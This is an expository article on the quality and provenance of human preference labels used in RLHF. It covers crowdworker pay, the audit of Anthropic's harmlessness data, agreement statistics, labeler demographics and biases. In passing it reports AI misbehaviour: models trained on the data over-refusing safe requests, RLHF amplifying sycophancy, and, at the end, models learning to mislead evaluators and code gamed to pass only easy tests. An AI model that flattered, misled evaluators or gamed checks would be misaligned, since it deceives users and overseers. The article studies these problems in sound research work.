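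Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on the crowdworkers. If earnings were roughly proportional to output, the fifty busiest people made a little under $1,000 each, for around sixty hours of work at two sets an hour. Paying by the set affected the data. Some workers wrote one message and resubmitted it many times with a few words changed, which Ganguli and colleagues attributed to the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible.

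Before designing the work, the researchers interviewed people who had handled safety for workers exposed to harmful content at large technology companies. The instructions warned workers specifically about what they might see and told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. No topic was compulsory. The researchers encouraged workers to take breaks, limit their hours and alternate with less unpleasant tasks, and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. The ethical review was informal and internal to the company.

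Anthropic took more precautions with a second job, in which workers read and classified 1,000 of the finished conversations. The researchers thought this work could be riskier because reviewers had to read material that other people had written. They gave it only to Upwork workers, whom they knew better, and paid by the hour, at least $20, because the experts they interviewed had advised against quotas. Reviewers could preview each conversation and skip it. Reviewers and researchers also shared a Slack channel.

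In an optional wellbeing survey, reviewers rated how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset and 0.24 each for nervous and afraid, compared with 1.73 for attentive. Several reviewers added that they enjoyed the work.

These results are encouraging, but they come from 49 responses by a pool of 15 people. The survey was anonymous and people returned it irregularly, so one person could have answered many times. A few people could also have been badly affected without it showing in the average, and the survey covered only the task just completed. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that the workers who attacked the models also enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, but they gave no wellbeing scores for the 307 people from Mechanical Turk. Those workers could choose their topics, which may have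 protected them, but they did most of the work and were paid by the set.

Of the 324 workers, 115 answered a demographic survey, and Bai and colleagues also reported answers from 28 of the select workers. In the two groups combined, 79% described themselves as white and 66% had a degree. Ganguli and colleagues compared these percentages with national census figures of 75.8% and 32.9%. Slightly more than half of the larger group were women, and nobody in it was under 25.

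### The 2024 audit of the public dataset

By 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited Bai and colleagues, and other developers had used the dataset to train over 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined the dataset's contents. They developed a set of categories by reading 400 harmlessness conversations, then classified the "chosen" versions of a random tenth of the 42,000 that Anthropic had released. The researchers did all the classification themselves, with one person judging each conversation.

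They found only 11.8% of the conversations acceptable, meaning the assistant declined to take part or explained why the subject was harmful. In 44.5%, the assistant was harmless only because it failed at the task, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% contained harmful answers or opinions, and were marked "chosen" because the alternative was worse.

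Crowdworkers had to pick the more harmful of two replies, and the other reply was marked "chosen." If both replies were harmful, a correct label would still mark a harmful reply as preferred, so these figures do not mean that the workers mislabeled nearly nine in ten conversations. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that the original labels were relative while their own categories were not. Each conversation had also continued from the more harmful reply at every earlier turn, so a judgment of the whole conversation would include text that a worker had selected for being more harmful.

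How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the data. A reward model can still learn something useful from a choice between a bad reply and a worse one. But a model trained to imitate the "chosen" replies will learn to give harmful or useless answers. Anthropic did not train its assistant this way. In the first stage of their experiment, the auditors trained their models to imitate the chosen replies, and then trained them on the comparisons with a method that needs no separate reward model.

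The experiment used three small, older models that had received little or no safety training. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the helpfulness data alone, it refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe requests. With the full dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe requests and 34% of the safe ones. The other two models changed similarly, refusing 44% and 63% of unsafe requests and 16% and 26% of safe ones. The test counted any answer containing certain phrases, such as "I'm sorry", as a refusal, so it included some confused answers, such as apologies for not understanding the question. The auditors thought the models had probably learned to give such answers from the many failed replies marked "chosen".

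Refusals also varied with the group a request mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that mentioned "young" people and 20% of those that mentioned "older" people. The auditors suspected that models had learned to associate some groups with harm, because words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data. They tested this by removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of fifty identity terms. Refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for another model, but rose slightly for the third. Since all three also refused fewer unsafe requests, part of the improvement may reflect a general decline in refusals.

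Chehbouni and colleagues also criticized Anthropic for leaving harm undefined. Some workers tried to make the model discuss violent crime, while others asked what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset gives these conversations equal weight and has no label for severity. Inconsistent ideas of harm can greatly affect the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and found that removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this test on its public comparisons, because they don't show who made each choice.

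Later researchers also found that most pairs in the dataset don't contrast a safe reply with an unsafe one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used an AI model to check 49,388 pairs and kept only the 8% in which the chosen reply was safe and the rejected one was not. The model classified 6.6% of the chosen replies as unsafe, compared with the audit's 43.7%. The two studies used different samples and judges, so neither figure is a reliable error rate for the whole dataset.

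Anthropic soon moved away from collecting harmlessness labels this way, and its Constitutional AI method used a model's judgments instead. But the data remains popular with other researchers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) used it in experiments with a much newer model. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cited the original work and found that fewer than half were about safety. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of making a model safe. Bai and colleagues had blamed part of that trade-off on their decision to have workers pick the more harmful reply.

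## What agreement between labelers shows, and whom they represent

Researchers checked early RLHF labels mainly by having two labelers compare the same pairs of outputs. The agreement rate is the share of pairs for which both choose the same output, so two labelers who agree on 73 of 100 pairs have an agreement rate of 73%.

Two people tossing coins would agree on about 50 of the 100, so the raw rate flatters them. The usual correction sets the level expected from luck at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

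$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P_o* is the observed agreement rate and *P_e* is the rate expected by chance. The result is called Cohen's kappa. With two answers in random order, *P_e* is 0.5, so an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle many raters and ratings on a scale. Both measures are negative when raters disagree more often than expected by chance.

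The corrected values in this table assume that luck alone would give 50%:

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labelers, with one another | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT's held-out labelers, with one another | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Summarization researchers, with one another | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 |
| Summarization labelers, with one another | 72% | 0.44 |
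| Summarization labelers, with researchers | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, with researchers | about 63% | 0.26 |

The held-out labelers came from the same vendors as InstructGPT's training labelers, but they took no screening test and produced no training data. Ouyang and colleagues considered both groups' agreement rates quite high for such a complex task. Bai and colleagues called Anthropic's 63% agreement rate poor compared with OpenAI's figures. The 63% figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate at predicting choices in this sample than in the full test set.

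Agreement rates also depend on how hard the comparisons are. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found rates of about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same model, and about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest pairs. That 20-point range is twice the gap between OpenAI's 73% and Anthropic's 63%. Anthropic's lower figure could therefore come from less careful workers, the lack of a shared definition of a good reply, or replies that were harder to tell apart.

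### What 72.6% agreement would mean if there were a right answer

Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that each labeler finds it with the same probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. Two labelers agree if both are right or, since there are only two options, if both are wrong. The agreement rate *A* is therefore

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

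Putting in 0.726 for *A* gives a *p* of about 0.84. Each labeler would be right 84% of the time, although any two of them agree on less than three quarters of the comparisons. A majority of three labelers is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.585 + 0.344 \approx 0.93$$

With five labelers, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. On these assumptions, OpenAI could have cut its share of wrong labels from 16% to 7% by paying for three judgments of each comparison instead of one.

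But the equation has a second solution, 16%. Labelers who were wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often, so the agreement rate alone cannot rule this out. The assumption of independence can also fail. If all labelers picked the longer answer, they would agree almost perfectly, and confident errors that labelers share would also raise the agreement rate.

Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a partial check of the assumptions above. Their labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and a single labeler agreed with the researchers at the same rate. If the assumptions held, labelers and researchers would each be right about 83% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, compared with the 77% actually observed.

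This close match shows that extra votes made the labels more predictable, but it does not show that there was a right answer. The numbers would be the same if nobody made mistakes and, on every comparison, 84% of people sincerely preferred one answer and 16% the other. Two people chosen at random would still agree 72.6% of the time, and a majority of three would still choose the more popular answer 93% of the time. Extra votes would then only outvote the minority, whose preference would appear in 16% of single labels, 7% of majority votes among three people and 3% among five.

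A reward model would learn this difference. If it fitted the single labels perfectly, it would score the popular answer 1.6 points above the other, compared with 2.6 points if it fitted the verdicts of three people. The final step of RLHF pushes the language model toward the popular answer in both cases, and harder in the second. Ouyang and colleagues recognized that following the average labeler may be undesirable, and suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, labelers from that group should get more weight.

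Disagreement could also be concentrated in certain comparisons. If everyone agreed on 45% of them and opinion was evenly split on the rest, the agreement rate would again be about 72.6%, and extra votes would not raise it. The rise from 72% to 77% rules out this extreme case for the summaries, though a milder version could still be true.

Letting people discuss their choices is one way to separate mistakes from differences in values. In Stiennon and colleagues' study of Reddit post summaries, researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Much of their disagreement probably came from oversight or uncertainty about the criteria, although some researchers may have given way to a colleague. Also, few people have deep convictions about summaries of Reddit posts.

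In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. The researchers measured the psychiatrists' consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if differences in ratings come from the responses and near 0 if they come from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. For one of the eight qualities rated, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict.

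The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third the person's culture. Each view was coherent and produced consistently different ratings, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues called averages of such ratings "arithmetic compromises". If one psychiatrist rates a response 1 because it is dangerously passive and another rates it 5 because it keeps a frightened person talking, the average of 3 represents neither judgment. Three people are too few to show how common such disagreement is among psychiatrists, but their ratings do show that it can persist despite training and shared instructions.

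### The unscreened labelers agreed more

OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for held-out labelers, who had not been screened. The gap is more than twice the combined margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The training labelers had passed a screening test that partly measured how often they ranked answers as the researchers did. If the test selected better judges and agreement measured quality, they should have agreed with one another more often than the held-out labelers did.

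The screening did not necessarily make the labels worse. The held-out labelers produced no training data and judged answers only for evaluation, where they could be comparing a weak GPT-3 answer with a good InstructGPT one, which is easier. The screening test also favored people sensitive to offensive or harmful text, who may have noticed more problems in each answer and weighed them differently. Or the unscreened labelers may have relied more on features that are quick to see, such as length and tidy formatting. To choose between these explanations, OpenAI would have needed to have both groups judge the same pairs and check the results against an independent standard.

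Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model without the labels of workers who had poor agreement rates, but this did not help. Removing labels that workers had given with low confidence made the reward model less accurate. Apparently even a labeler who often disagrees with others provides some useful information, and losing that data does more harm than keeping the errors.

Bai and colleagues' largest reward model at Anthropic was trained only on crowdworkers' choices, yet its choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did. A model trained on many people's choices can average out their separate mistakes, much as a majority vote does, but not a mistake that most of them make. Low agreement between individuals therefore need not make the reward model equally unreliable.

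There may also be no clear group of bad labelers to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's judgments of harm varied within a single theme and compared this with what random answers would give. Most people were more consistent than random, but their consistency ranged continuously from very high to quite low. A developer who dismissed everyone below some cutoff would be choosing that cutoff arbitrarily and might lose people with unusual but sincere opinions.

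### Testing InstructGPT on people it had not learned from

High-quality labels may still come from people with unusual tastes. To test whether their reward models had learned the tastes of particular individuals, Ouyang and colleagues divided the training labelers into five groups. They trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time, each time leaving out a different group for testing. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time (± 0.4) and those of labelers in the left-out group 69.6% of the time (± 0.9).

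Guessing would be right half the time, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over chance. Most of what they had learned therefore applied across the team, with a small part specific to the people in the training groups. The held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. Together, these results are good evidence that InstructGPT did not merely match the preferences of the forty people who trained it.

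These results are much weaker evidence about everyone else. All five groups came from a team that the same researchers had hired, tested and instructed. The held-out labelers came through the same vendors and also did paid work for OpenAI. If people who sign up with these vendors share some habit, such as a liking for confident and polite answers, it will appear in every group, and a model that has learned it will pass both tests. A team of forty was too small for a harder test, which would leave out a whole group, such as everyone from one country, and include people who had never seen OpenAI's instructions.

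Agreement averaged over all prompts is also a poor measure of agreement on controversial ones, which were rare. About 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content and about 1% for a moral judgment. The labelers could have been divided on every moral question and changed the overall agreement rate by less than a percentage point. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they still needed to study requests on which people disagree and broader groups of users.

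### Whom OpenAI aligned InstructGPT to

Ouyang and colleagues avoided saying that they had aligned their model with human values. They said they had shown that the method could align a model to a particular group of people for a particular purpose, and gave four caveats about who that group was:

- The labelers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they often disagreed with one another.
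- Because the researchers instructed the labelers, the labels also reflect the preferences of the researchers and, through them, of OpenAI.
- OpenAI's customers sent most of the prompts, which determined what the model learned to do well. Their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. A company may want a chatbot that keeps people on its site as long as possible, for example, and labelers could not see how anyone would use an answer.
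- The customers were an unusual group themselves. For most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased it toward their networks.

Critics of early RLHF have concentrated on the first caveat, but a more varied team of labelers would not have removed the other three. Four hundred labelers from eighty countries would still have followed the instructions of OpenAI's researchers and judged answers to its customers' prompts. A high agreement rate can even reflect the researchers' influence, since detailed instructions tell labelers how to settle conflicts they would otherwise have settled differently from one another.

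Some later projects tried to remove that influence. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared answers according to their own opinions instead of a set of rules. Developers can see from this how much people differ, but they then have to decide what to do about the differences.

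Ouyang and colleagues did not think wider participation could solve the whole problem, because no model can suit everyone's preferences at once. They suggested training models that could adopt the preferences of different groups, but noted that a model one group likes can still affect everyone else.

### How much the choice of people matters

The largest early attempt to measure this was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which was built from 8,011 conversations. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about subjects that divide people where they live. Each opening message brought replies from up to four models, and the participant rated each reply on a hidden scale from 1 to 100, with no guidelines on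 what made a reply good. Participants earned £9 an hour.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. People in different regions also asked about different things, and a model may handle some subjects better than others.

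Their experiment on who chooses the model is more relevant to InstructGPT. The researchers drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample matched to the US census, found each group's favorite model and calculated how well it suited the whole sample. Smaller groups more often chose a model that suited the whole sample less well. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices than mixed groups for the population as a whole but worse choices for people who were not white, which the overall average does not show.

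No model satisfied a majority. When the most popular one competed with three others chosen at random, a US participant had at most a 45% chance of rating it highest, compared with 25% by luck. Kirk and colleagues' participants chose among finished models, whereas InstructGPT's forty labelers made many thousands of small judgments about individual answers. Collecting that many judgments would have reduced the effect of any one careless choice, but it did not make the group of labelers more diverse. PRISM's sample was also limited, since everyone spoke English and had signed up with the same crowdwork site, and participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

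A year earlier, Pei and Jurgens had asked in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* whether people's backgrounds affect their labels. Their dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people in samples matched to the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. Agreement was fairly low, with an alpha of 0.29. On average, Black participants rated the same comments about 0.3 points higher than white participants did, and people in their early sixties rated them about 0.3 points higher than people under 25 did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

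Pei and Jurgens also argued more generally that using agreement rates to measure quality assumes that every item has a true answer and that disagreement is a mistake. This assumption is reasonable when annotators mark the verbs in a sentence, but doubtful when they decide whether a comment is offensive. They concluded that a balanced pool of annotators was important for reducing bias.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed the offensiveness ratings and cast doubt on the evidence for that conclusion. Pei and Jurgens had allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being harsher raters. Each participant rated about fifty comments, so if one older participant was unusually strict, the analysis treated this as about fifty separate signs that older people are strict. When Maurer and colleagues gave each person an individual baseline,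 none of the differences between demographic groups remained significant. With only 262 participants, real differences of 0.3 points could be too small to detect, so the reanalysis shows that the original evidence was weak but doesn't show that the groups rate alike.

### Background explains a small part of disagreement

Later, larger studies do find differences between groups. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related subjects from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. After allowing for individual differences between raters, they found that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants.

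But people within each group disagreed nearly as much as people in general, so one woman hired to represent women would mostly have given her own opinion. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women, and between 0.33 and 0.44 within the political and racial groups.

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of combining ratings by majority vote. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on the majority's verdicts. Some of that gain may come from having more training examples, since each answer had about three ratings and a vote turns them into one. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat ratings that differ from the majority as errors.

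Two other papers show that the effect of background varies with the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics predicted ratings strongly in a large dataset on toxicity but only weakly in one on chatbot safety, although agreement was about equally low in both. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. All demographic groups chose the action showing a given trait about equally often. This is a counterexample to the claim that background always matters, although groups with the same average can still differ over particular scenarios.

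*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) gives the best estimate of the effect's size. The researchers searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. On average, age, gender and ethnicity accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters, and so did cultural zone, a grouping of countries whose people give similar answers in surveys about values. Cultural zone improved predictions in six of the eight datasets even after the researchers allowed for demographics.

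Roughly nine tenths of the differences between raters therefore had some other source. One possible source is raters' attitudes, such as how much importance they give to protecting the vulnerable. In Maurer and colleagues' analysis of four datasets, attitudes often predicted ratings better than age or gender did. Background mattered mainly in combination with the text being rated. For example, older people reacted more strongly than younger people to hateful words. When the researchers split the 4,309 raters of one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both, so findings from even a well-balanced sample may not hold in another.

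A small average effect can still matter greatly for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimated that if labeling ignored culture, about 10% of the items they examined would be labeled safe even though people from some cultures considered them unsafe. Maurer and colleagues recommend collecting more labels from more varied people on items likely to divide labelers, and fewer on the rest. For example, they would ask many women of different backgrounds to label a comment containing a slur against women.

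## Errors that lay labelers reward or miss

Some bad labels have causes other than differences in background and opinion. Suppose a user asks why a program crashes, and a labeler compares a short, hesitant answer that is right with a long, confident one that is wrong. A labeler in a hurry may pick one without reading either. Another may read both and choose the incorrect answer because it sounds authoritative. A third may check both as carefully as time allows and still choose the incorrect answer because the mistake is hard to see.

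A developer can use a simple test to catch labelers who rush, but those who are swayed by tone or can't find a bug will pass it easily.

### How each error reaches the reward model

Careless clicks are roughly random. Suppose attentive labelers would prefer the right answer with probability *p*, and careless work reverses a share ε of the labels. The dataset then shows a preference of

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

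If labelers prefer the right answer 84% of the time, reversing 10% of labels lowers the recorded preference to 77%, and reversing 30% lowers it to 64%. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.7 points to 1.2 with 10% reversed and 0.6 with 30%, but the right answer stays ahead until half the labels are reversed. Collecting more labels can make up for much of this loss.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of wrong labels by reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset and training two reward models on it. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Someone clicking at random is right half the time, so those rates are what you would get if between a third and two thirds of the labels came from people who never read the replies.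 A developer could easily overlook the early stages, because reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy at predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points.

A bias that labelers share does not average out. Suppose that, between two otherwise equal answers, they choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. The reward model will score agreement about 0.2 points higher. If training then continues to the best balance between the score and the penalty for departing from the earlier model, the share of agreeing answers changes from *q* to *q′*:

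$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Here Δ is the 0.2-point advantage and β is the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a model that agreed with the user in 20% of its answers would end up agreeing in 65%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means endorsing a user's false belief. They also showed that there is little to amplify if the original model almost never endorses false beliefs.

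Hiring more labelers per comparison would make this bias slightly worse, since a majority of three would choose the agreeing answer 57% of the time. Agreement rates would not reveal the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that labelers may develop the same bias because they work under the same conditions.

If labelers judge honestly but can't tell which answer is right, their choices split evenly. The reward model then learns nothing about correctness from those choices, so its scores depend on other features, such as tone. If the wrong answer looks better to most labelers, the reward model learns to prefer it.

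Such errors are also concentrated in close comparisons, where they may do the most damage. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs hardest to tell apart, the reward signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the clearest 30% left most of it intact. Confused labelers would do less harm than this, because they still get about half of the close pairs right.

### Screening Mechanical Turk workers

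Screening removes a lot of careless work, but it is wasteful. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could evaluate summaries. They admitted only US workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Even so, 62 of the 200 who took the screening test failed an attention check, a highlighted line telling them to ignore the question and pick particular answers. Only 26 made at most one mistake on the test, and 12 of those finished ten longer tasks. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

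Eight of the twelve screened workers completed a later set of ratings and agreed with one another far more than 276 unscreened workers did (an alpha of 0.53 versus 0.08). Removing unscreened workers who had worked too fast or done too few tasks barely raised that group's alpha.

The selected workers' accuracy is less certain. On a sample of 50 questions, their ratings had almost no correlation with those of experts (0.03). The margin of error, from −0.61 to 0.65, was too wide for Zhang and colleagues to draw a conclusion, and they warned that their method did not guarantee correctness. They also calculated that the test paid only about $2 an hour, which may have contributed to the high failure rate.

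Workers blame much careless work on the people who post the tasks. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers discarded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. The remaining respondents said clear instructions and fair pay affected how hard they tried. They wanted more examples, and one complained that the usual ones were too obvious to help. Nearly half wanted to know how their labels would be used.

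The lowest pay respondents would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. Very high pay could lower quality, because workers hurried to finish as many tasks as possible before others took them all. Bonuses encouraged effort only if workers trusted the client to pay them.

The survey also casts doubt on some common quality controls. When a task had a minimum completion time, workers often finished early and did something else until the time was up. They resented and avoided clients who rejected work without explanation. Anthropic had used the "Masters" qualification for recruiting, but the surveyed workers considered it unfair and largely ineffective, partly because nobody who joined after 2019 could get it.

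Respondents stood to gain from recommending better pay, and the survey did not measure the quality of their work under different conditions. Nearly half also admitted giving false answers to demographic questions, which is a reason for caution about demographic surveys of labelers. Still, their advice closely resembles how Stiennon and colleagues had treated their labelers.

Asking labelers to justify their choices is another check, but a weak one. Wu had 50 people on Prolific, a crowdwork site popular with researchers, compare chatbot replies and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected and called it their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some wrote plausible reasons for preferring the reply they had rejected. The page showed only one reply, so the experiment partly tested memory. Participants may also have chosen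 carefully in the first place, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove that they did.

### Crowdworkers who used language models

By 2023, crowdworkers could have a chatbot do a writing task for them. That June, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries apart from human ones collected in an earlier study, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It flagged between 33% and 46% of them, depending on the confidence threshold. Given the small sample, the true share could have been between 20% and 61%. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests that it produced few false positives.

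A follow-up on Prolific the next month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. In a second experiment with 720 people, the researchers directly asked some not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy the text. Estimated use was 16% in this group, compared with 28% among people who faced no restrictions.

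The summaries flagged as machine-written kept more of the abstracts' essential terms (40% compared with 31%) but were more alike. Screening for writing quality could therefore have favored people who used a chatbot.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem has grown on Mechanical Turk but not everywhere. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to about fifty people on each platform in the summer of 2025. They judged from pasting and other behavior that more than 80% of respondents on Mechanical Turk had used a language model, compared with fewer than 10% on Prolific, though they could not confirm individual cases. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so this common filter had not excluded the suspected users. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the answers.

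*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 people who had paid crowdworkers to write text, and 44 reported seeing machine-written responses. The other 56 may have prevented such responses or failed to notice them.

These findings don't apply to the labels behind InstructGPT or Anthropic's first assistant, which OpenAI and Anthropic collected before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The studies also concern writing, where a chatbot saves a worker several minutes. Workers have less reason to use one when choosing between two replies, because they can guess with one click if they don't want to read them. Demonstrations that developers bought from crowdworkers after 2022 are more likely to have come from a chatbot.

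### Hedging, confidence, length and flattery

InstructGPT sometimes responded to a simple question by saying that there was no single answer and listing several possibilities, even when one was clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. They suspected, but did not test, that labelers had therefore tended to reward hedging, which is easier to recognize than justified doubt, and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

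Without such an instruction, people seem to trust answers that sound confident. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make chatbots answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers on Prolific marked the errors in each answer, a separate group rated overall quality, and the researchers checked a sample. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

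In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different question, and crowdworkers rated it below the relevant answer more than 97% of the time. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the factual errors they missed, but checking facts takes more work than noticing that an answer is off topic. Refusing to answer lowered a chatbot's overall quality rating much more than a factual error did.

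Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive is preliminary and comes from comparing finished models that differed in many other ways.

Wu's experiment suggests that careless labeling can give a reward model a bias toward long answers even when none of the labelers has one. As the share of randomly reversed labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about quality, yet the reward model still tended to score long replies higher.

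*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided early evidence on flattery from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. It described each pair of replies by 23 features and calculated which ones predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Other things being equal, workers somewhat favored replies that matched the user's beliefs. But a reward model trained on human preferences also favored truthful replies, so the data did not teach models only to agree.

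A larger analysis suggests the bias is weaker and less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (October 2026) used an AI grader to measure how far replies in three datasets sided with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and 1.5 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries.

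Agreeing is often right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated the cases by whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the difference was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Among Chatbot Arena voters, the difference in the second case was 23.4 points. Labelers therefore don't reward flattery uniformly. But Shapira and colleagues' result means that even a small preference for unwarranted agreement can have a large effect after training.

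### Errors that careful evaluators miss

People miss some errors even when they have a financial incentive to find them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could spot a model's mistakes before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it with their own tests.

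The researchers had already screened these evaluators. They hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then used a trial to remove those who were careless, blindly agreed with the model or seemed to be using ChatGPT. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task.

Wen and colleagues trained reading models with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, code earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

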